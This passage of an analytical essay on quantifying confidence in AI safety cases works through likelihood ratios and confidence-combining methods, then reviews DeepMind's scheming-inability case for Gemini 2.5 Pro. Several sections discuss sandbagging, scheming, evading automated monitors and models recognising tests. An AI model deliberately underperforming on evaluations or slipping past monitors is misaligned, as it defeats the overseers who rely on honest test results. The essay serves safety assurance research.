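*Working alone, with this scaffold and at most 20 million tokens per attempt, the model fails more than half of exercises like these 60, each of which involves breaking into a single practice system.*

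This claim does not cover apprentices, non-experts or the risk of release. Before making a claim about apprentices, the developer should first check that the tasks measure skill, by giving them to beginners, apprentices and professionals working without AI. If beginners did as well as apprentices, a score of 12 would have no particular meaning.

A trial could test claims about non-experts by using the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. A group of apprentices doing the same tasks would provide the comparison that the safety claim needs. The trial should include exercises on deception, with informed volunteers as targets, and on finding out-of-date systems in a practice network.

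Until then, the developer can't accept the remaining doubt on either of Hawkins and colleagues' grounds. Both missing routes are ordinary forms of attack, so counter-evidence could easily exist, and nothing else in the safety argument addresses either route.

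## Weighing the evidence and combining the doubts

The hypothetical developer now has a list of doubts about its hacking test, but a reader can't work out from the list how strongly the low score supports the safety claim. For that, the reader has to ask how much more expected the score is if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the numerical answer:

LR = P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)

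C is the claim, here that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and E is the test result, here a low score. The numerator, P(E | C), is the probability of that result if the claim is true. It is rarely in dispute, because a harmless model nearly always scores low. The denominator, P(E | ¬C), is the probability that a dangerous model would score just as low. Weak elicitation, a grader that rejects good answers and badly chosen tasks all increase it.

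The odds on a claim after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio: the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a model is harmless, and that a harmless model would score low 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. The ratio for a low score is then 3. If the claim was as likely to be true as false before the test, a low score raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, and confidence in the claim from 50% to 75%.

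Several confirmation measures express how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. Barrett and colleagues describe two, named after John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Ellery Eells. A third, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

- Keynes: log [P(C | E) / P(C)]
- Eells: P(C | E) − P(C)
- Good: log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

This table applies them, with logarithms to base 10, to the same test and two different starting points.

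| | Confidence before the test: 50% | Confidence before the test: 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after the test | 75% | 96.4% |
| Keynes | log (0.75 / 0.50) = 0.18 | log (0.964 / 0.90) = 0.03 |
| Eells | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.964 − 0.90 = 0.06 |
| Good | log 3 = 0.48 | log 3 = 0.48 |

The final confidence is higher in the right-hand column, but the test contributed less to it, a problem Barrett and colleagues warn about. A developer who was already sure that its model was harmless will still be sure after the test, regardless of how good the test was.

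Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example from software. A program passes its tests, and the oracle that judges the output may be faulty, much as an AI evaluation's grader may be. They calculate 99.49% confidence that the program is correct, but their inputs already put it at 98.5% before any test. On their figures a correct program passes 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07%, a ratio of only 3. (The input table that they print gives about 14% for an incorrect program, which would make the ratio about 7.)

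The weight of a result also depends on the exact score. The hypothetical developer treats any score below 12 of 60 as inability. Suppose that a harmless model would solve each task with a probability of 10% and a dangerous one with a probability of 20%, and take the log at face value. For the 6 tasks solved in the first run, the ratio is

(0.1⁶ × 0.9⁵⁴) / (0.2⁶ × 0.8⁵⁴) ≈ 9

in favour of inability. For the 10 tasks solved with the larger token budget, the same calculation gives 0.35, so that score is almost three times as likely to come from the dangerous model. Both scores pass the developer's rule, but the second is evidence against the claim.

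### When all the tests share a flaw

A developer can make up for a weak test by running many only if the tests can go wrong separately. Let u be the probability that a capable model, meaning one that has the dangerous ability, would still score low on every test because of one shared cause, such as a poor scaffold or deliberate underperformance.

1. If the claim is false, the probability that every score is low is at least u, because the shared cause alone contributes that much.
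2. If the claim is true, the probability that every score is low is at most 1.
3. The likelihood ratio for all the low scores together is therefore at most 1/u, however many tests there are.

If the claim starts at even odds, confidence in it can't exceed 1/(1 + u). When u is 0.2, the evidence can raise the odds to at most 5:1, or 83% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19:1, so u must be no more than 1/19, or about 0.05.

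The next table shows how quickly extra tests stop helping when u is 0.2. It assumes even odds and that a harmless model always scores low. When the shared cause is absent, a capable model has a 30% chance of scoring low on each test, independently of the others. The last column shows the result of wrongly treating the tests as fully independent.

| Low scores in a row | Chance that a capable model would produce them | Correct confidence in inability | Confidence if the tests were independent |
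|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 79% | 84% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 82% | 92% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 83% | 98% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 83% | 99.97% |

The tasks within a single evaluation usually share a scaffold, a budget and a scoring program, so the same limit applies to them. In the invented evaluation, the 6 solved tasks gave a ratio of 9. If there is a 20% chance that a shared cause would make a capable model perform like a harmless one, the ratio falls to about 3.5.

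The limit applies to what the tests can add, so the final confidence still depends on the confidence before testing. At u = 0.2, someone who was 90% confident beforehand can reach 98%, while someone who began at 25% can't get past 63%. A developer who reports very high confidence based on similar tests must have had most of it already, and should explain where it came from. The previous model's harmlessness is a poor reason for that earlier confidence if the new model is much more capable.

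Measuring u is difficult because it concerns only capable models, so a developer learns nothing about it by testing a weak one. One approach is to take models with a known hidden ability, such as password-locked models, and count how often the testing procedure recovers it. If the procedure succeeds in all n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Ten successes in ten trials give a limit of 26%, and a limit of 5% requires 59 successes in 59 trials. The two teams in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging study worked with only five models, some of them honest. Such trials also cover only the kinds of hiding that researchers know how to build.

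It is usually easier to find evidence with a different weakness. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for what a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁:

P(C | E₂ and E₁) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The second piece of evidence helps most when it would be surprising given the first alone but unsurprising if the claim is also true. In the table's example, a tester who has seen four low scores should put the probability of a fifth at 99.6%, so seeing it raises confidence by only 0.3 points. Suppose instead that the developer can show it removed hacking material from the training data, and that this evidence has a ratio of 4 and can't fail for the same reasons as the tests. The combined ratio is then 5 × 4 = 20, and confidence reaches 95%, which ten thousand more hacking puzzles with the same flaw would not achieve.

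### Adding up the parts of an argument

Tests with different weaknesses can make up for one another, but a safety argument also contains steps that must all hold. Barrett and colleagues studied a small fragment of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, adding their own details. The fragment's claim is that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline. The developer has to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five, and withdraw the model within one. Each step has a piece of evidence and a side-claim, and a further side-claim is that no time passes between the steps. The argument needs all seven parts.

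Barrett and colleagues combined the parts in two ways, both from Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier work. The product method multiplies the seven confidences, which is exact if the parts are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt in each part (1 minus the confidence) and subtracts the total from 1. This gives a lower bound on confidence however the parts are related, because the chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that this method also depends on independence.

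With illustrative confidences of 60% to 90%, the product is 17%. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the other method gives zero. They then worked out how high the seven confidences, if equal, would have to be for 95% overall:

- Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927.
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929.

Both round to 99.3%, the figure Barrett and colleagues report. The calculation in effect divides a 5% allowance of doubt among the parts, so an argument with 100 necessary parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues think even 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach for claims about how people and companies will behave.

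That requirement may be too strict. Dependence weakens a set of tests because a shared cause can make them all fail together, but when every part of an argument is necessary, failures that coincide do less harm than failures that happen separately. Seven parts with 95% confidence each give 65% overall if no two ever fail together, 70% if they are independent, and 95% if they always fail together.

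### Where the numbers come from

To get confidences for individual parts, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which they gave 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to the copies whose answers changed least.

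Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which opened after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's users: its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. They then asked it about eight doubts listed in the cyber template. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the doubts that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model schemes and gets around fine-tuning. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these doubts.

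Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, and Barrett and colleagues value the method partly for this reproducibility. But the whole panel is one model answering many times, so a mistake in its training will affect every answer. Agreement among the answers therefore has the same limit as agreement among tests with a shared flaw. Nobody can yet check a 67% estimate that commercial pressure will deter a shutdown, whereas the Metaculus questions had known answers. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacked recent information and suggest adding human experts.

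Rough figures can still help an author decide what to work on first. In the seven-part example, if better evidence raised the figure for detecting attacks from 60% to 85%, the product would rise from 17% to 25%, whereas raising the figure for withdrawing the model from 80% to 90% would lift the product only to 20%.

### Choosing the calculation to fit the argument

In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use. With both methods, confidence falls with every added step and hardly depends on the shape of the argument. Their new method begins with all the scenarios in which the main claim would be false. Each supporting claim rules out some of these scenarios, and confidence in the main claim depends on how much they rule out together. An author therefore has to decide how the supporting claims overlap before calculating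 anything.

They illustrate the choices with three supporting claims that have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the supporting claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product, using 89% and 95% for the later steps once the earlier ones hold | 76% |
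| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Average weighted by share (50%, 30% and 20%) | 86.5% |
| All rule out the same scenarios | The highest of the three | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole claim, with independent weaknesses | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three figures give anything from 55% to 99.7%, so the judgement about dependence can matter more than the figures themselves.

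When an author doesn't know how the claims are related, Bloomfield and Rushby use Fréchet bounds, the limits that hold whatever the dependence. For two claims A and B with confidences a and b:

- Both are true: max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)
- At least one is true: max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

The lower limit in the first line is the sum of the doubts. The lower limit in the second line applies when the claims rule out the same scenarios. Suppose two hacking tests each justify 80% confidence that a model can't carry out an attack. If the tests' weaknesses were independent, together they would justify 96%. If the tests share a scaffold and a grader, and the developer can't show that their weaknesses differ, the safe figure is still 80%.

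Whichever calculation the author chooses, the method then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence and automatic analysis of the code gives 90%, which combine to 99.5%. Multiplying by 90% confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse enough leaves 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. If the only doubt is about independence, this is too pessimistic, since the combined confidence is at least 95% by the second Fréchet bound.

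Bloomfield and Rushby also rework Barrett and colleagues' fragment as a sequence in which each step depends on the one before, and get 21.8%. They leave out the side-claim that no time passes between the steps, to which Barrett and colleagues gave 80%. Including it brings the result back to 17%. For arguments with more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. A person has to draw it, because the safety argument doesn't record the dependencies.

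The invented developer's confidence argument depends on all four of its entries holding. Suppose the developer repairs the elicitation, contamination and grader entries until it can justify 95% confidence in each, but can justify only 50% for its proxy tasks. The product is 43%, and the Fréchet bounds are 35% and 50%, so no further work on the other three entries can bring the total above 50%. An ordinary average would give 84%, which hides the weakness of the proxy-task entry. The low total means that the argument is weak, but the model may still be harmless.

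### The case against numerical confidence

One of Graydon and Holloway's main complaints in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) is that averages can hide a weak point. They wrote the report for NASA and published a journal version in 2017. The report covers twelve earlier techniques, not including Bloomfield and Rushby's. The inventors had usually supported their technique with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples to see whether the answers stayed plausible, and found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce and one had an unsuitable example.

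In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards. Twenty have been designed out, with formal proofs as evidence, and the technique gives the overall safety claim a support score of 0.80 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then replace one proof with evidence scored 0.05 for safety and 0.90 against it. The overall score falls only to 0.77 and the technique still accepts the argument, although a safety engineer would want to know why one hazard was apparently uncontrolled.

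The scores also depend on how an analyst counts hazards. Graydon and Holloway report that merging 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one lowers support from 0.77 to 0.08, even though the system and the evidence are unchanged. Their 0.08 matches a division by 21, but only three hazards remain after the merge. The correct average is 0.56, which is still a large drop.

Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has trustworthy data on how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, so the inputs are expert opinion. Few of the papers explain what an acceptable result would be, so a reader can't tell whether 80% is good enough. Graydon and Holloway also warn that readers may trust a judgement more because it is expressed as a number. They ask for proof that different analysts get similar answers, that equivalent arguments get similar scores, and that low scores go with more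 accidents. Consistency alone isn't enough, since a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. For the same reason, consistency alone wouldn't validate Barrett and colleagues' panel.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these failures come from using one calculation both to judge the argument and to measure confidence in it. In their approach, people first decide whether the argument is logically sound and whether any objection remains unanswered, and only then attach numbers. A claim with evidence heavily against it would fail at the first stage, so the other 20 hazards could not hide it. On relabelling, they argue that hazards usually divide naturally, and that splitting a body of evidence into ten parts should lower confidence in each part. A simpler answer is to weight hazards by their share of the risk, so that splitting one leaves the average unchanged.

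Bloomfield and Rushby also test their method on another of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. In the original technique, lowering confidence that the hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 89% to 86%. They instead treat completeness as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it. Confidence in safety is then 76.5% when confidence in completeness is 85%, and below 0.1% when confidence in completeness is 0.1%.

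The reply deals with the extreme cases, which are rare in AI evaluations. The claim that 60 puzzles can stand in for real attacks is neither close to certain nor plainly false, but somebody still has to declare it true or not at the first stage. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how weighty evidence must be. The reply also doesn't answer the request for trials with working analysts. Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked the probabilities in one example "from the air", and they see the main value in exploring how the answers change. In their 2022 report, they recommended such numbers mainly for less critical systems and for assessing leftover doubts, which would exclude a release decision that could lead to mass harm.

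Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

### When to use words instead

Numbers are worth reporting when they come from counts. The hypothetical developer can report a grader's sensitivity with its uncertainty interval, the sampling error from 60 tasks, and the share of hidden abilities that its procedure recovered. It has no such data for its proxy tasks. A figure of 50% there would be one person's impression, and multiplying four such figures would give a result that looks like a measurement but isn't one.

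A qualitative scale is the better choice when the main inputs are opinions, when the answer changes greatly with an assumption about dependence that nobody can check, or when the decision-maker is likely to take a percentage at face value. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on numerical estimates of risk while engineers worried about how its seals would behave in the cold. But loose wording is also dangerous, and they cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently.

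The author therefore needs to define each grade before seeing the results. For example, "strong" could mean that two tests with different weaknesses agree and outsiders have repeated both. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case graded its evidence on a five-level scale of this kind.

An author who uses grades still has to combine them, and the arithmetic above gives two rules for doing so. A conclusion can't have a higher grade than the weakest entry it depends on, and more tests with the same flaw don't raise a grade.

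Turning grades into numbers and averaging them can hide a serious doubt about a single hazard. Graydon and Holloway found this in a technique that scores evidence from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). A system with ten hazards scored 1.85 overall, although the only evidence on one of them was an engineer's opinion that it probably wasn't under control.

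## A worked review of Google DeepMind's evaluation-based safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case that depends on low test scores in much the same way as the invented developer's. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's language models, lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. In April 2026 six outside reviewers published a step-by-step examination of the case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

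### The argument and its tests

The top claim is that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Let H mean that a misaligned model causes severe harm. Let S mean that it has stealth at the level of the most skilled people, and A that it has basic situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant facts about itself and its setting. The argument is then:

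1. H → (S and A): severe harm requires both abilities.
2. Not S or not A: the model lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore, not H.

The logic is valid, but the reviewers want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities, because either might be enough alone. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its instructions. Strictly, this is an objection to step 1. Showing that both abilities are missing would still help, because the conclusion would hold even if one turned out to be unnecessary for harm.

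DeepMind bases step 1 partly on a comparison with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. For situational awareness, DeepMind cites expert consensus.

Step 2 depends on 16 tests. In the 11 situational-awareness tests, the model works as an agent on a computer and meets an obstacle it can overcome only by learning something about its own setup. In the five stealth tests, it has to cover up an action, word a message so that an automated monitor doesn't react, break rules that someone checks only occasionally, spot a pattern in the oversight, or sway a person's decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the cover-up and monitor tests and failed most of the situational-awareness tests. The models did better at swaying people's decisions,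 succeeding without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

Phuong and colleagues listed many weaknesses themselves. Some concern step 1:

- A model with superhuman coding or hacking ability might cause harm that its overseers can't understand, without needing much stealth.
- A model acts faster than a person and has more opportunities, so it may need less stealth.
- Overseers may watch AI less closely than employees, because it produces so much work or because close oversight is expensive.

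Others concern the tests:

- The tasks may be too hard or too specific, so a model that fails them might still be able to sabotage code or research.
- Sandbagging, awareness of being tested, or a scaffold that later improves could all make the scores too low.
- The human results used for comparison are few and noisy.

DeepMind considered these doubts important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers found no estimate of the risk left by these doubts and no explanation of why it was acceptable.

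### How the reviewers worked

Each of the six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. Bloomfield helped design the review, which followed Assurance 2.0. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

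The work went through seven steps:

1. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts. They repeated this pattern of individual work followed by discussion throughout, to avoid groupthink.
2. They asked which decision, system, setting and period the case covered.
3. They drew a model of the deployed system with 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. In their view, DeepMind's tests examine only one of these, the language model.
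4. They worked out routes by which the model could cause severe harm, then compared these with DeepMind's theory.
5. Two reviewers took one branch of the argument each, looked for defeaters at every node, and criticised each other's lists.
6. They graded the test evidence and checked the sources cited for step 1.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. These attack its reliance on evaluations, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model alone without evidence about the company's processes.

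In the second step, the reviewers found gaps in the case before looking at any scores. DeepMind said the case covered internal deployment, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

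The reviewers' search for routes to harm produced the strongest challenge to step 1. In one scenario, an engineer gives a coding assistant access to systems close to live services. The assistant submits a plausible change that passes the automated checks, a reviewer approves it, and the change later causes a widespread outage. The assistant doesn't need stealth or situational awareness to cause this. The reviewers judged such scenarios moderately plausible without further safeguards.

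The reviewers also cite two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both show that one bad change can get past ordinary oversight. But Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and neither accident involved scheming. The accidents are most useful as an objection to the wording of DeepMind's top claim, which covers every kind of harm from a misaligned model even though the paper's argument covers only scheming.

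The expert consensus was weaker than DeepMind's diagram suggested. One of the two sources cited for it, a paper by Ngo and colleagues, also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that the literature shows that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety, but not how much of it a model needs to cause severe harm.

The published review lists 20 defeaters and credits DeepMind with already raising ten of them. The reviewers say their structured method helped them find important concerns, but no second team worked without it for comparison. They also report that many of the concerns were evident on first reading, particularly to the more experienced reviewers. Their initial notes contained points that the structured work had not developed, including that DeepMind treats scheming ability as something a model either has or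 lacks, when a model might have part of it.

### How strongly the tests supported the claims

For each claim, the reviewers compared how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They published no likelihood ratios because the probabilities were highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was over what the tests measured. Instead, they used five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. A grade describes how much the evidence should change confidence in the claim, not the probability that the claim is true.

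They applied the grades to three questions about each group of tests: whether the tasks are a good proxy for the ability, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether the result transfers to the deployed system.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good proxy for the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
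| The deployed model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

The safety case depends on the bottom row. For stealth, the final grade is lower than either grade above it, because transfer to deployment adds further doubt. Tools, memory and permissions could help a model do things it can't do in the test.

The reviewers got much evidence from only two of the five stealth tests, covering up an action and evading a monitor. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both. The rule-breaking test is less informative because a model could fail it through poor planning. The reviewers are inconsistent about the last two tests, which concern patterns in oversight and influence over people. They call the results nearly uninformative when they grade the evidence, but weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in their counter-case.

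A different problem with the situational-awareness tests is that most of them depend on the same step. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file, which holds the settings it runs under. In one of the nine, for example, a setting limits the length of the model's output and the task requires something longer. The other two tests involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in a log. A model that never thinks to check its settings will fail all nine, so the nine failures are close to a single piece of evidence.

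The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. A model that repaired the tool, read the log and solved one of the nine configuration tasks would score 3 out of 11, or 27%, which looks like inability even though the model passed at least one test of each kind.

DeepMind's own account of situational awareness has three parts: knowing facts about language models and their settings, using those facts, and seeking new information. The reviewers found no argument that the tasks cover all three. The tasks also mostly fit within a single session, so they miss anything a model could learn gradually through memory or repeated use.

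Uuk and colleagues labelled these tests strong despite doubt about whether the result held outside the test. The reviewers graded that inference separately, so their assessment reflects the doubt.

### The objection to the evaluations

Sandbagging is a more serious problem here than in the hacking example, because a model needs some situational awareness to recognise a test and underperform on purpose, and these tests are meant to show that the model lacks that ability. A model with no situational awareness could score low, but so could one with a great deal of it. DeepMind also can't argue that its model has no motive to hide anything, since the top claim is supposed to hold even if the model is misaligned. The reviewers found no technique applied against sandbagging and no analysis of how the conclusion would change if it had occurred.

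In places they ask for proof that no sandbagging took place, which nobody knows how to provide. More practically, they advise developers to state which measures against sandbagging the testers used and did not use. Training the model on solved examples, as Taylor and colleagues recommend, would have been one such measure.

A related objection is that the tests record what a model does, while the claim is about what it can do. If a model leaves a configuration file alone, the log is the same whether it failed to notice the file or noticed it and chose not to change it. A well-behaved model might make that choice because it thinks changing its own settings is forbidden.

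The reviewers also object that DeepMind tested the model apart from the system that would surround it. The model did have a simple agent setup on a Linux machine, but in use it might also have a prompt that describes the deployment, a memory store that carries facts between sessions, or a tool with more access than the task requires. Any of these could give the model awareness it lacked in the test.

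The human baselines and pass marks are weak for simpler reasons. DeepMind advised taking the baselines with "a pinch of salt" and called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The baselines include so few people that it is hard to say how far the model fell short of top human stealth. The reviewers worry that the pass mark for situational awareness may be too low, but in an inability argument that error is cautious, because more models count as capable. The dangerous error would be a mark so high that a model with real but unreliable ability failed.

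Their broadest argument is that tests of behaviour alone can never support a decision with such high stakes. They say that systems able to cause severe harm typically must have failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹. Showing that by testing, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion trials without a failure. Google reports 50 attempts for most models in later runs of these tests, and 50 trials without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 6%, at the same confidence.

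This argument would defeat any inability case based only on tests. It also compares two different things, because 10⁻⁹ describes how often a system fails in operation, while the DeepMind tests measure whether a model can do something at all. It does support the reviewers' more modest point that DeepMind relied on one type of evidence and never argued that this was enough.

### Research paper or release document

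The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. They acknowledge that DeepMind may have meant it as exploratory research, where undefined terms and open doubts would be normal. The evidence about DeepMind's intent is mixed. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's public summary of the model, cites the case. But in September 2025, version 3 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", with no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

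DeepMind also made the criticism possible by publishing the structure of its argument, naming its own defeaters and releasing the tests. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. They had no access to internal documents, so when they report that a hazard log or a description of oversight is missing, they can show only that DeepMind didn't publish one. To counter the authors' confirmation bias, they deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, so a long list of faults was likely. They don't claim that severe harm will occur.

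The review contains no reply from DeepMind. It came out after the case had expired by its own terms, since DeepMind had limited it to immediate successors within four months. The reviewers wanted measurable conditions for expiry because AI developers are constantly working to improve the planning and awareness that the case assumes are missing.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates DeepMind's argument and applies the same tests to Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google ran the tests on a similar earlier version and expected the final model to perform similarly. On the test about patterns in oversight, Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower than the Gemini 2.5 models. Such a drop in a generally stronger model could come from refusals, a change in the setup or deliberate underperformance, and anyone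 making a confidence argument would have to determine which.

The low scores also affected how Google interpreted other evidence. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter this, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. Google was now using the inability claim in a release document to discount a worrying result, though it still had no explicit risk acceptance criteria for the tests behind that claim.

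Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, went further by making stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level". A model that reaches this level gets periodic assessments of the remaining risk, covering its tendencies, its abilities, the defences around it and high-risk uses inside the company. Google requires a safety case only at higher levels. A model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk, so a finding of inability can now be enough to accept the risk. The level is also lower than the one in DeepMind's argument. It requires only enough stealth to get around basic oversight, which a model could have while being far less stealthy than the most skilled people.

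Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections for capability levels, a holistic assessment of loss-of-control risk with its own key assumptions, and the model's alignment. This structure is broader than an inability argument alone.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) starts from DeepMind's case to build a new one that relies mainly on control measures. It keeps many of the defeaters but treats them as less serious because safeguards now support the conclusion. It also says there are strong reasons to remove the inability branch altogether.

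### One branch as a confidence argument

The safety argument in the situational-awareness branch has three steps: (1) scheming that causes severe harm requires basic situational awareness, (2) a model that fails the eleven tasks lacks it, and (3) Gemini 2.5 Pro fails them. The next table gives the confidence argument that should accompany the second and third steps. It uses the four entries from the invented evaluation and adds three that this case requires.

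| Entry | Claim the author owes | Open doubt | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The claim describes one named system in one named setting | "Internal deployment" could mean one laboratory or a whole company | A list of users, tasks, tools and permissions |
| Elicitation | A model with the ability would have passed, even if it wanted to hide it | A misaligned model might fail on purpose | Scores after training on solved examples, and a trial of the procedure on models with known hidden abilities |
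| Contamination | Earlier exposure to the tasks did not lower the score | DeepMind published the tasks, so a successor may recognise them as tests | Fresh tasks for each new model, run beside the old ones |
| Grader | The scoring recorded every real success | The reviewers found no independent check of the test software | A hand-checked sample of successes and failures |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Nine tasks require the same insight, and poor tool use could also cause failure | Tasks for all three parts of the ability, over several sessions, with controls |
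| Pass mark | The mark separates models that have the ability from those that lack it | DeepMind called its thresholds somewhat arbitrary | Results at several marks, all fixed before the run |
| System | The result holds for the system that people will use | Memory, prompts and tools could supply missing awareness | The same tests on the full system |

None of the review's 20 defeaters concerns contamination. Contamination matters more here than in the hacking example because the tasks have been public since 2025, and a model that recognises a test of situational awareness has evidence that it is being watched.

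The controls in the proxy entry would be easy to run. For each task, testers could run a second version in which they tell the model which setting is blocking it and that it may change the setting. If the model then succeeds, it probably failed earlier because it didn't notice the obstacle or thought the change was forbidden. If it still fails, the original task measured its skill with tools and is weak evidence about its awareness.

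Some doubt would remain even with all this evidence, and the author would need a reason to accept it. What DeepMind published supports neither of the grounds that Hawkins and colleagues give for doing so. Counter-evidence cannot be called unlikely, because nobody had tested the model with memory or over several sessions. The stealth branch cannot make the argument insensitive to the doubt, because it relies on the same kind of test, and a model that was deliberately underperforming could fail both sets.

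The test results do support a narrower claim:

*Working within a single session and with DeepMind's scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably notice and remove the obstacles in its own setup that these tasks contain.*

This claim doesn't cover a system with long-term memory, or a model that would deliberately fail the evaluations. A company could still rely partly on the claim to deploy a model if monitoring and tight permissions were the main safeguards keeping the risk low, but it would then need evidence that those safeguards work.

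## Deciding whether the remaining doubt is acceptable

The invented developer and Google DeepMind were both left with doubts they had no good reason to accept. Hawkins and colleagues give an author four ways to reduce an assurance deficit. The table shows how each applies to the invented hacking test.

| Response | Hawkins and colleagues' illustration | What the invented developer could do | Doubt that comes with it |
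|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system | Add a hardware backup when nobody can show that the software is reliable enough | Add a filter, separate from the model, that blocks requests for help with break-ins | Non-experts may find ways around the filter |
| Limit its use | Restrict the conditions in which people use the system | Sell access only to security firms whose identity it has checked | Someone may steal or resell a firm's access |
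| Change the safety argument | Add an independent source of evidence | Run a trial that compares non-experts with and without the model, including on deception | Paid volunteers may not try as hard as criminals |
| Gather more evidence for the confidence argument | Test more of the software's functions | Write 240 more tasks and raise the budget to 200 million tokens per attempt | The new tasks are still puzzles |

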